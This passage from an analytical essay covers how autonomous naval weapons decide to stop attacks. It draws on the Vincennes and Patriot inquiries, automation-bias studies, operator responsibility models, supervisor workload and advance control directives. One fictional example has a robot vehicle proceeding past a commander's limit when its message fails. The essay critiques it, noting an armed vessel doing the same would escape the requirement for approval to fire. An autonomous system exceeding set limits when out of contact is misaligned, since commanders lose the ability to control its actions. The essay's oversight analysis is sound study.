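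A threshold implies a judgement about how bad each mistake would be. In the simplest case, where the attack hits either an enemy or a civilian ship, 90% is the break-even point if sinking the civilian is judged nine times as bad as letting the enemy escape. A threshold of 99% implies a ratio of 99 to 1, and 66% implies about 2 to 1. The right ratio surely differs between a missile boat that is about to fire on tankers and one that is heading home.

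The commodore could choose, before each mission, the score below which the vessel breaks off an attack, or headquarters could fix it in the rules of engagement. If neither does, the vessel will use whatever value an engineer entered during development, perhaps for a test range with no civilians on it. Whoever chose the score has made part of the captain's decision to stop, possibly without realising it. This score is separate from the one needed to start an attack, and engineers have a practical reason to set it lower, because otherwise the vessel would break off and resume with every small change in the evidence.

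Sparrow and Lucas consider making a vessel ask a human supervisor, rather than simply stop, whenever the risk of hitting an illegitimate target exceeds a set level. They see two weaknesses in this approach. Estimating that risk may be no easier than identifying the target, and asking requires a communications link, which an enemy may have cut and which can reveal the vessel's position.

The vessel could also move closer. The law requires feasible precautions, and a captain need not take unlimited risks with a crew to be surer of a target. Sparrow and Lucas argue that much more may be feasible with nobody aboard. An uncrewed submarine might have to use active sonar or even surface to identify a ship, although either could get it destroyed. They also give the counterargument that a navy may reasonably protect a valuable vessel, particularly if other people's lives depend on its mission.

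However high the probability that a target is hostile, a vessel may have to stop its attack for other reasons. For example, the probability may be 99.9% but a passenger ferry may be alongside the target.

### Can machines track changes that matter morally?

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) attributes to Peter Asaro and Noel Sharkey the argument that the whole project of autonomous weapons fails because machines can't do the reasoning that the law requires. In Devitt's summary of their argument, an autonomous weapon that attacks without supervision in a complicated environment can't follow the reasoning behind necessity, distinction (telling legitimate targets from people and objects that nobody may attack) and proportionality. It also doesn't adapt when morally relevant features of the situation change.

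The reply begins with older weapons, such as the arrow, which an archer can't control in flight. Devitt observes that for most of the history of long-range weapons, people have accepted that if something changes after the shot, the result may be terrible without being immoral, because whoever fired did the best they could with what they knew. A missile already in flight often can't be recalled either. Ruling out every weapon that fails to respond to change would therefore rule out a large part of every navy's arsenal.

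This is a good answer to the claim that every weapon must track every change, but a much weaker defence of slow autonomous boats. Devitt accepts that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the decision and its consequences, and on what could go wrong in that time. The archer also had no way to call the arrow back, whereas a navy that sends a boat on a four-hour attack can usually fit it with a communications link, a camera and some means of stopping it. Attackers must take feasible precautions when they choose their weapons, so it might be a failure of precaution to choose one that nobody can stop when a stoppable one was available and would have worked.

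Devitt also argues that if a child walks into the target building after a missile's launch, it would be better if the missile could abort by itself. A machine that detects some changes is better than a missile that detects none, though it may still be worse than a captain. Much of the dispute arises because critics compare autonomous weapons with a careful officer, while supporters compare them with an unguided shell.

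David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues for autonomous weapons in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*. He says automatic target recognition can reduce misidentification because software is not affected by fatigue, stress or hunger, and that uncrewed aircraft can watch a target for longer before using force. Both points apply to boats, and the overloaded crew of the *Vincennes* shows why the first matters. But Deptula offers no test results. He also claims that autonomous weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they select targets, but a weapon can select the wrong targets.

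Distinction is probably easiest for machines at sea. Sparrow and Lucas point out that there are fewer civilians than on land, and that radar and sonar tell military from civilian ships better than sensors tell fighters from bystanders in a town. Military submarines are easier still to identify, since few civilian submarines resemble them. Merchant ships are much harder, because one may be a lawful target if it is carrying enemy troops, and that depends more on its cargo and orders than on its appearance.

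Sparrow thinks that judging proportionality requires an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future, whereas Lucas hopes that they will eventually judge it better than people do. Software has improved greatly since the two wrote in 2016, so Sparrow's pessimism about what computers can understand needs retesting. Naval battles involve fewer units and fewer civilians than battles on land, which makes the calculation more manageable. But winds and currents can carry oil from a sunken ship a long way. Better software could predict where the oil will go, though somebody would still have to decide how much a coral reef or a fishing ground is worth, because measurement can't settle that.

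Devitt borrows a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick that is more useful here than a general verdict on machines. In Nozick's account, someone knows a fact only if they would have believed otherwise had the fact been different. Engineers can apply this test to one kind of change at a time. In a trial, they can replace the missile boat with a fishing boat and see whether the software's estimate falls, or put dummies in the water beside a damaged hulk and see whether the vessel withholds its second shot. If the software has no category for surrender, its output will not change when the target lowers its flag, however accurately it classifies ships.

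## How well do people and machines reconsider an attack?

Much of the best public evidence comes from air defence accidents, because official investigators examined them minute by minute. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread correct data from their ship's computer and shot down an airliner. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries accepted wrong classifications from their computers and shot down two friendly aircraft. Such cases can show how reconsideration fails but not how often, because an attack that somebody calls off in time seldom leads to an inquiry.

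### What the *Vincennes* recorded and what its crew reported

On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civil and military aircraft shared. The ship's missiles hit the airliner about seven minutes later. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

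According to the tapes, the aircraft climbed steadily from take-off until the missiles struck. Its transponder, which answers radar signals with a code, sent only the kind of code airliners use. But the crew told their captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter and, later, that it was descending towards the ship.

The F-14 report probably came from a single reading. The sailor responsible for identification saw a military code on a separate indicator, which did not follow a moving target automatically. He had left it pointing at the area around Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so he may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never linked that code to the airliner, but the sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague added the label to the airliner's symbol on the large shared screen.

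One officer did object, jumping up to tell Rogers that the contact might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers was also still reconsidering the attack at 20 nautical miles, where he had planned to fire but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft.

When the aircraft was inside about 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that it was losing altitude, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Rogers's air defence adviser could have checked the reports by glancing at the readout in front of him, but he passed them on. He testified that he had worked with the people making the reports and had no reason to doubt them. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

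Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit that belief. Fogarty also offered more ordinary explanations. The petty officer may have confused range with altitude on his display, or he may have called out only ranges, which others mistook for altitudes. Some of the testimony is also unreliable. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

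Senior officers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, considered that unlikely, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. The ignored warnings were weak evidence, because Fogarty found that they did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and that the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency.

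Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. This is limited evidence in favour of machines. A crew member had labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" as it left the coast. Software that fired on any such aircraft if it kept coming and did not answer would have destroyed the airliner even with accurate altitude data. The data could have saved it only if somebody had programmed the software to treat a steady climb as a reason not to fire. The ship's large screens could not show altitude, which Fogarty and Crowe both wanted to change.

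### What the admiral knew when he agreed

About three minutes before the *Vincennes* fired its missiles, its crew told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, that an Iranian F-14 was approaching. They said they would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away, and asked whether he agreed. Less, who was aboard his flagship at a pier in Bahrain, agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first, which they were already doing.

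Less had no usable real-time data link, so he could not have checked the reports from the *Vincennes*. According to the investigators, he took into account the aircraft's identification as an F-14, its inbound course, and his own instruction to give a warning. Both the identification, which was wrong, and the course came from the ship.

A second approval catches more mistakes when the superior has information separate from the captain's. Suppose, for illustration, that a captain wrongly identifies one contact in 20 as an enemy, and such a superior catches four out of five of those mistakes. The two of them together then mistake only one contact in 100 for an enemy. If the superior has only the captain's report, the rate stays close to one in 20, however senior or careful the superior is.

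The mistaken account continued up the chain of command after the shootdown. The ship reported that it had destroyed an F-14, and the task force repeated this to its superiors. In his first public statement, Crowe described the airliner as diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

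The frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles from the *Vincennes*, was tracking the same aircraft on its own radar. Its captain correctly judged at the time that the aircraft was no threat, based on its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals from it and what earlier flights had done. Members of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular airline flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing them.

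The published timeline does not show that this judgement reached Rogers. Three minutes before the missiles hit, a superior had put the *Sides* under Rogers's tactical control, so the officer who judged the aircraft better was now his subordinate. The comparison is a little unfair to Rogers, because the aircraft was not flying towards the *Sides*, nobody was shooting at the ship, and its captain gave his account after the outcome was known.

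This is one case, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a senior officer's approval adds an independent check. For an uncrewed vessel, a lieutenant on another ship with a working radar could be a better check than an admiral who sees only the vessel's conclusion. A modern data link would help the admiral if it carried the track, with its altitude and speed, as well as the label. Of the three questions a reevaluation has to answer, an admiral is usually best placed to judge whether the attack is still wanted, but Less's main problem was that he could not tell what the target was.

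### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American batteries carried out 11 engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that nine of them destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18%. Three airmen died in the two friendly aircraft. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado that its software had classified as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the software had classified as a ballistic missile.

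The crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The machine might have corrected its own mistake given more time, but the crew was trained to act quickly. Waiting would also have been dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the crew's own radar. The inquiry partly blamed the computer's classification criteria, which were generic and much too loose for the known threat from Iraq. With tighter criteria, the crew might not have had to choose between waiting and firing.

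Several things that could have stopped the attack were missing. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that this was one of several contributory factors. The battery was also in what FlightGlobal (2004) calls "autonomous mode", for a reason connected with its communications equipment. In air defence, that term usually means that a unit is acting without direction from a higher headquarters, however much or little the machine does by itself.

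The wider network did not help much either. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Other systems did not reliably share or match their tracks, and the link to the battery's own battalion was sometimes weak. Like Admiral Less, a battalion commander with a poor link would have had little to add.

Hawley traces the crews' trust back many years. Patriot's operational tests had shown that its software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information never reached operator training or procedures. The Army put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. The general who commissioned Hawley's work complained of "absolute trust in automation". According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot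 officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had weakened.

US Central Command's investigation found no negligence, as the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported. The crew had fired in what they believed was self-defence, within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The finding fits Hawley's account quite well, because he considers the procedures a large part of the problem.

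His review is a case study based on inquiry documents, interviews and observation of training. It can't separate the effect of too much trust from the effects of a failed transponder and a one-minute deadline, so it can't rule out that a sceptical crew with the same display would also have fired.

### What Patriot did well

The Patriot system performed well against its intended targets. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

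Whether the two shootdowns amount to a high error rate depends on the denominator. They were 18% of the 11 engagements, but only about one in 20,000 of the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew. The rate per engagement leaves out all the aircraft that the batteries correctly left alone. The rate per sortie makes the batteries look more reliable than they were, because many of those flights probably never came near a battery or looked like a missile.

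An admiral deciding whether to trust a vessel's order to fire would want something like the first figure, while someone deciding whether to send the vessel through a busy strait would want something like the second, multiplied by the number of ships there. The board made this point about Patriot. With around 60 batteries and other firing units, and possibly millions of occasions on which one of them observed a friendly aircraft, even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen eventually.

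The board thought that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. It recommended more control by operators. But the Patriot already had human crews, and they had a minute to decide. Hawley insists that soldiers must really make the decisions, and that uncritically accepting the system's recommendation does not count as deciding.

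The board's public summary has no figure for how often Patriot misclassified a friendly aircraft and then corrected itself before anyone fired. That figure would be the best measure of how well the machine reconsiders. Because no crash follows a successful correction, someone would have to search the recorded data for these cases, as Fogarty's team searched the tapes from the *Vincennes*.

### Experiments on automation bias

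Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It can make people act on bad advice, as the Patriot crews did, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Experiments can isolate it better than accident investigations because a researcher can vary the advice and keep everything else the same.

In a survey experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

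If sailors behave in the same way, a short familiarisation course could make them worse supervisors than no course at all. But sailors may well behave differently. The participants were members of the public who had not spent years in an organisation that rewarded firing early, and nobody's life depended on their survey answers. The experiment is good evidence that background knowledge changes how people treat an AI's advice, but it can't provide an error rate for a warship's operations room.

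Trials with military operators can get closer to the real job. *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, by Tate and Cooke, describes Intelligent Ship, a three-phase project run by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. In the second phase, military advisers worked with a network of AI programs in a simulated naval scenario. The researchers qualitatively assessed trust, usability and the operators' grasp of the situation. Such assessments can reveal a confusing display or a badly designed role, but they do not measure how often an operator would stop a mistaken attack.

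The project identified some reasons why reconsidering an attack might be difficult. Different AI programs can recommend conflicting actions, so the team experimented with another program to arbitrate between them. If this happens before the operator sees the recommendations, the operator may never learn that the programs disagreed, and disagreement is one of the more useful warnings that something is wrong. Tate and Cooke want the arbitration to be explainable, which would help.

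They also suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime, to stay familiar with the job and learn the automation's limits. The decline in the Patriot officers' skills strongly supports this. Much of the practice would have to come from simulations, because warships meet serious threats too rarely to provide much data for training people or software.

A test of reconsideration would have to include some wrong recommendations without telling the operators which ones. Researchers could then count both the mistaken attacks and the justified attacks that each operator stopped. Without the second count, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score. It would also be useful to have half the operators record their own view before seeing the machine's, because on the *Vincennes* the F-14 label shaped much of what the crew believed afterwards.

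Software also needs to be tested on whether it would break off an attack when a second picture contradicts the first. Developers can report how often their software recognises a ship in a photograph, and BAE Systems measured shooting accuracy in its gun trial, but neither result shows whether the software would reconsider an attack.

### How much of the decision belongs to the operator?

An operator who approves 99 out of 100 recommendations is formally in charge of every attack. Douer and Meyer try to measure how much such an operator actually contributes in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They call this "causal responsibility" and distinguish it from the operator's official duties and legal liability.

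One model uses information theory to calculate the operator's share in a decision. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A simple version of the model compares how uncertain the final decision is before we know anything about the case with how uncertain it remains once we know the machine's recommendation. The operator's share is the second number divided by the first.

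Suppose the software recommends attacking half of all contacts, and the operator departs from its advice in one case in 100, equally often in each direction. The final decision is then still an even split between attacking and holding fire, which has an entropy of one bit. Once we know the recommendation, the remaining entropy is:

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits

The operator's share is about 8%. If the operator departed from the advice in one case in ten, it would be about 47%.

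The measure does not show how well the operator judges. An operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. One who checked each case and nearly always found that an excellent machine was right would score about the same as one who never looked at the screen. A low score is a reason to find out why the operator agrees so often, and the test with planted errors is one way to do that.

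Douer and Meyer contrast their approach with an older formula for a single event, in which a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If the vessel can't fire without the operator's approval, N is zero and the operator's responsibility is 100% for every attack that goes ahead.

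The operator could have stopped any particular attack by refusing, even if the machine's recommendation predicts nearly every outcome across a hundred cases. Douer and Meyer prefer to measure the human's average share in determining outcomes because a designer can estimate it before anybody uses the system. They find that this share is often low even when people keep important functions, and conclude that broad policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading.

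That conclusion is persuasive about the phrase "in the loop", which describes little more than a person's place in a process. The numbers are less convincing because the model assumes that the characteristics of the person, the machine and their surroundings stay stable and that the analyst knows them, while a wartime enemy will try to change them. The model also leaves out how long the operator has to decide. An operator with 40 seconds and one with 40 minutes would get the same score if they overrode the same share of recommendations, though only the second had much chance to reconsider.

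### One supervisor and twelve vessels

A person supervising several vessels has even less time for each decision. In a hypothetical example, each vessel requests a decision every ten minutes, and the supervisor needs 90 seconds to review the evidence and answer, which is 1.5 times as long as the Patriot crew had.

If each decision takes 90 seconds and each vessel needs one every ten minutes, one supervisor can serve at most six vessels. Twelve vessels would require 18 minutes of work every ten minutes.

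Six is optimistic because it is based on requests arriving at regular intervals. If they come at random, some will arrive close together and have to queue. The table gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request, estimated with a standard queueing formula.

| Vessels | Work arriving every 10 minutes | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 minutes | just over 1 minute |
| 6 | 9 minutes | nearly 7 minutes |
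| 12 | 18 minutes | keeps growing |

With six vessels, the average wait is already longer than the four minutes the frigate's missile took to reach its target. An enemy attack could cause longer waits than randomly timed requests do, since it might make all six vessels send requests at once. The supervisor would then start on the last request seven and a half minutes later.

With twelve vessels, the backlog of unanswered requests grows by eight minutes every ten minutes and reaches 48 minutes after an hour. If a vessel then sends a request about whether to continue an attack, the answer will probably arrive after the attack is over.

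The supervisor could keep up by spending only 50 seconds on each request and never taking a break. Automation bias is most likely here, because the quickest way to answer is to accept whatever the machine recommends. A navy could add a second supervisor, but each would still be working nine minutes in every ten. It could also set the software to send fewer requests, but the software would then decide which changes were worth a person's attention.

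Too little work is also a problem. The Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, so most crews spent most of their watches with nothing to shoot at. Hawley's project began with a general's worry about the crews' lack of vigilance. A supervisor who receives no requests for three weeks, then one from every vessel within a minute, would face both problems on the same watch.

If the supervisor of twelve vessels spends 90 seconds on each request, they can answer only about 56% of them. If the vessels carry on when nobody replies, nearly half of the attacks that were supposed to have a person's approval go ahead without it. If they hold fire, an enemy can prevent many attacks by giving the supervisor too much to look at.

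## Can a commander settle in advance when a vessel must stop?

A commander can settle in advance some of the conditions under which a vessel must stop. The vessel can apply limits on place, time and number of shots without help, because it needs only a position, a clock and a counter. Limits that depend on what is happening around the target are much harder to write, because whoever writes them has to imagine the situation beforehand and the software has to recognise it when it occurs.

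Someone still has to write instructions for what a vessel should do when it gets no answer. The supervisor of twelve vessels could not answer every request in time, and jamming can keep an answer from reaching even a single vessel. Whatever the vessel does then, a person chose it earlier, even if that person was an engineer picking a default setting.

### A directive borrowed from medicine

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous weapons, modeled on the advance care directives that appeared in the 1970s. In an advance care directive, a patient records which treatments doctors should give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide, usually to refuse something such as tube feeding near the end of life. Like the patient, the commander can think carefully in advance but will be out of contact, or too slow, when the weapon acts.

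A long planning process produces the directive. A team that includes the commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts runs the system through scenarios at a speed people can follow, slowing down a system that acts in fractions of a second and speeding up an undersea patrol on which nothing happens for weeks. From these runs they work out which actions to permit and what should trigger each one, and the commander signs the directive. At sea, the vessel compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, takes the action it authorises, and keeps a record to send when communications return.

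Devitt lists nine things a directive might contain, including the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, how much risk the commander will accept, and who is responsible for each function. She leaves the details to each state, so her proposal gives a method for setting stop conditions but doesn't specify any.

The officer who signs would need to know the system thoroughly, while more senior commanders would need only a summary of the main decision points and limits. Officers well below the admiral could therefore make many of the detailed judgements.

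Devitt acknowledges evidence that medical care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is very hard to discuss every combination of illness and treatment beforehand. But she argues that machines may be easier to plan for than patients, since designers can restrict them to a few functions and they won't change their minds.

A medical care directive goes to doctors and relatives, who may notice that it doesn't fit the case. For example, a patient who refused resuscitation with cancer in mind may be choking on a piece of food. When an autonomous vessel is out of contact, nobody reads the commander's directive after it is signed and before the vessel fires. Medical directives have disappointed even with people to interpret them, and a naval directive would have to work better without that check.

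### Orders that a computer can check

At the Naval Postgraduate School in California, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, developed a way of writing orders that an officer can read and a computer can check. The missile manufacturer Raytheon funded the work, and Wu was one of its engineers. The method has three steps:

1. Planners write the order. They divide the mission into phases, each with a goal, and set out what the vessel does next after success, failure or an "exception", such as a possible breach of an ethical limit. If a launch fails, for example, the vessel starts troubleshooting, whereas an exception makes it wait for instructions. The order uses a structured vocabulary, with goals such as "search", "patrol" and "attack", which software can translate for different kinds of vehicle.
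2. Software checks the order for gaps and contradictions.
3. The planners run the mission in simulation and correct what goes wrong.

*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare* (Brutzman, 2020), a set of conference slides, gives a short example of an order for an underwater vehicle. The vehicle searches area A and, if the search succeeds, takes samples there. It then searches area B, meets another vessel in area C and travels to a recovery point. If the search of A fails, it goes straight to B, and if the sampling fails, it goes straight to the recovery point. The order has 18 possible sequences of success and failure, and all of them include the trip to the recovery point. A person could confirm that by hand in a few minutes, and a computer could do the same for a much longer order.

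The school's researchers checked every possible outcome of the missions they gave Aries, an eight-foot underwater vehicle of the 2000s, and showed that the orders accomplished what the team intended. Its predecessor had used more flexible, human-style reasoning, which nobody could in general prove correct for a given mission. But Aries's software had no ethical limits. The team added the "exception" outcome later, and by 2020 had demonstrated it in a simulated eight-phase mission to recover a sailor who had fallen overboard.

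One of their four planned missions deals much more directly with when to stop. An enemy makes a hospital ship give off a warship's electronic signals. Under one version of the order, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles attacks as soon as it detects the signals, and the result is a war crime. Under the other, the vehicles must first compare the signals with other evidence and get a person's permission, and they hold fire, raise the alarm and search for the real enemy.

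This study compared two flow diagrams rather than running a trial, so the vehicles in the second version spared the hospital ship because the researchers had drawn it that way. Much of the ship's protection also comes from the requirement that a person approve an attack. With the link jammed, the vehicles could not get that approval, so they would attack neither the hospital ship nor a real warship.

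### Five limits an order can carry

The table gives an invented example of each kind of limit and one way it could go wrong.

| Limit | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Fire only inside a marked box | Without satellite navigation, the vessel's error about its own position grows |
| Time | Launch nothing after 06:00 | Permission lapses with a dangerous boat in range |
| Target type | Attack only one class of missile boat | A neutral navy owns the same class |
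| Number of shots | Fire two missiles at most | The vessel wastes both on decoys |
| Events that require a question | Ask first if the target has stopped | Nobody can answer |

Brutzman and colleagues would write rules of engagement partly in this form, using safe zones, periods of permission and time-outs for delegated authority. They also list ordinary reasons to end a task, such as low power, damage or danger to friendly forces, but had not yet worked out how to express all of these precisely in their vocabulary.

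Some limits could apply to every mission. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, suggests general restrictions on the types of target and the situations in which forces may use lethal autonomous weapons. But he thinks most restrictions should depend on the operation, and wants staffs to work through a checklist each time. That seems right for a ship, since an area of sea that is empty in January may be full of fishing boats in May. He also warns against keeping the authority to release such weapons at unnecessarily high levels, and a distant headquarters is less likely to know that fishing boats are in the area.

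The time limit is especially useful because it works when nobody can reach the vessel. Suppose permission to attack lasts two hours and the commodore's destroyer renews it with a short coded message. The vessel can receive the message without transmitting, so a renewal doesn't give away its position. If headquarters changes its plan just after the link fails, the vessel can start attacks under the old plan for at most two hours. But an enemy can also keep the vessel from starting attacks by jamming the link for two hours. Jamming the link until a twelve-hour permission expires is much harder, but with that permission the vessel might attack a ship almost twelve hours into a ceasefire.

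The order also has to specify which actions the time limit covers. A missile launched at 05:55 may hit its target after 06:00, which matters a great deal if a ceasefire starts at 06:00 but hardly at all if the commander only wanted to limit launches. For an explosive boat on a four-hour run, "no attacks after 06:00" could mean that the boat must not set out after 06:00, or that it must abandon an attack already under way.

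### What a vessel does when nobody answers

Devitt's directive authorises particular actions across a range of scenarios. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses her term for a looser arrangement based on mission command. In this arrangement, the machine takes the subordinate's place and may delegate parts of the job to other machines.

In a fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. If its exposure to detection rises above normal, the robot must report immediately. If a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. Before it leaves, the robot repeats the main points of the order back to the commander. This precaution would also suit a ship.

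On the way, dust makes the robot easier to see, so it slows down. This adds only 2–3% to the journey, and the robot tells the commander without asking for a decision. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The only acceptable detour adds 7%, so the robot asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. The robot sends a second message saying it is going ahead. It is partway round the detour when the commander receives the news and approves the route.

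Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative a good human subordinate would show. For a casualty they are probably right, because waiting beside the tree could kill the soldier. But the robot relaxed the limit just when the commander could not enforce it, and the approval came after the detour had begun. If an armed vessel treated "ask before firing" the same way, the requirement would no longer bind it when its communications were jammed.

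An order therefore has to separate the limits that the machine may exceed when it can't contact a person from those it may never exceed. A limit on travel time belongs in the first group, and a requirement for a person's approval to kill surely belongs in the second. The story doesn't cover this, because the robot never has to decide whether to fire.

For the vessel as a whole, the commander has three basic choices when the link fails:

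| Response | What it protects | What it costs under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Nobody dies because of outdated orders | The enemy can switch the vessel off, then find it and perhaps seize it |
| Return | The navy is less likely to lose the vessel | The vessel leaves its post, and an enemy may follow it to the fleet |
| Continue the last order | The vessel keeps doing its job | Nobody can cancel an attack after the plan changes |

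A vessel that heads home when jammed can be away for longer than the jamming lasts. If it travels at 20 knots during an hour of jamming, it ends up 20 miles away and needs another hour to get back, which gives the enemy two hours to reach the tankers.

Peacetime trials are a poor guide to how much a rule to stop when the link fails would disrupt operations in war. The link might fail on only 2% of patrols in peacetime, but an enemy that discovers jamming halts the vessel will jam the link whenever it wants to get past. The link will then fail most often when the vessel is most needed. A navy therefore also has good reason to keep its chosen response secret.

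Continuing probably causes harm less often than stopping does, but the harm could be far worse, since one attack after a ceasefire might restart a war. The danger also tends to grow as the vessel's orders get older. This is a reason to let the vessel continue under a permission that expires.

A vessel can have different instructions for different tasks. It could keep scouting but start no new attacks, then head for a meeting point after three hours. Delegated Autonomy Levels would fit this arrangement because they can differ between scouting and striking. An attack already under way needs its own instruction, because less can change before a boat reaches a target ten minutes away than before it reaches one three hours away. Another ship might also take over supervision by short-range radio. Brutzman and colleagues think such a transfer is feasible for a vehicle tracking a lifeboat.

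The vessel must also be able to detect that it has missed a message. Brutzman and colleagues point out that one lost message about a permission can invalidate everything the vessel does afterwards. They suggest digital signatures, so that an enemy can't forge an order, and a shared log that shows any gap in the sequence of messages. But the log shows a gap only when a later message gets through. If messages normally arrive every ten minutes, the vessel can at least treat a longer silence as a sign that it may have missed one.

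### An order for one night

Suppose the commodore who is escorting the tankers sends an armed vessel ahead for the night with this order:

1. Patrol the marked area, and fire only at targets inside it.
2. Launch nothing before 02:00 or after 06:00.
3. Attack only enemy missile boats that two independent sensors have identified and that are heading towards the tankers.
4. Hold fire if any other vessel is within five miles of the target.
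5. Fire no more than two missiles.
6. Ask the destroyer before attacking a boat that has stopped, turned away or sent a distress call.
7. If the link fails, keep patrolling within the same limits, and hold fire whenever rule 6 requires a question.

This is a fairly careful order. It covers all five kinds of limit and includes an instruction for lost contact, and software could check its rules for contradictions.

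At 03:30 a ferry strikes a mine and sinks. An enemy missile boat pulls sixty passengers from the water and heads for the nearest port, which lies beyond the tankers. By 04:30 the enemy is jamming the link. The autonomous vessel detects the boat inside its area, and two sensors identify it as a missile boat. With the ferry sunk, there is no other vessel within five miles. The boat is moving steadily towards the tankers and has sent no distress call. This meets every condition for an attack, so the autonomous vessel fires.

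The commodore meant rule 4 to protect civilians but wrote it to cover civilian vessels, because civilians at sea are usually aboard one. Software that tested every combination of the seven rules would not have found the mistake, because none of the rules covers passengers on the target. A captain might have noticed the crowded deck, or remembered that the ferry's distress call came from the place the boat had just left, but might also have missed both at night from twenty miles away.

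A commander can add rules in advance about when the vessel must stop, but each rule covers only a case that someone has already thought of. For example, a commander can add a rule to hold fire if more than twenty people are on deck. The enemy may then line up sailors on deck to prevent an attack, or the next boat may carry its passengers below, where the rule does not count them.

An order can also go wrong by leaving out something the vessel ought to do. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel near a stranded ship with Australian citizens aboard. The vessel could help only by giving away its position. If the order contains no instruction about rescue, the vessel will probably sail on, even though nobody decided that it should.

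### Would a rule to stop in unforeseen cases help?

Adding the obvious eighth rule, "If this order did not foresee the situation, hold fire and ask," would have made no difference on the night of the ferry. The situation satisfied all the other rules, so nothing in them would have led the software to classify it as unforeseen.

To apply the eighth rule, the vessel needs some measure of how unusual a situation is. Devitt's directive offers a starting point, since it says the system should identify differences between what it senses and the data its planners provided. An infrared image of a deck packed with people might differ enough from the designers' images of missile boats to count as unusual. But every encounter differs from the plan in some way, so someone has to decide which differences matter.

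Suppose that one encounter in 100 is unforeseen, that the software flags 80% of those and 10% of ordinary ones, and that the vessel holds fire whenever an encounter is flagged. In 1,000 encounters, it will hold fire in eight of the ten unforeseen cases, miss the other two, and hold fire needlessly in 99 ordinary ones. A commander who loses patience with the false alarms will make the software less sensitive, so it will miss more unforeseen cases. An enemy could also learn to behave oddly so that the vessel holds fire.

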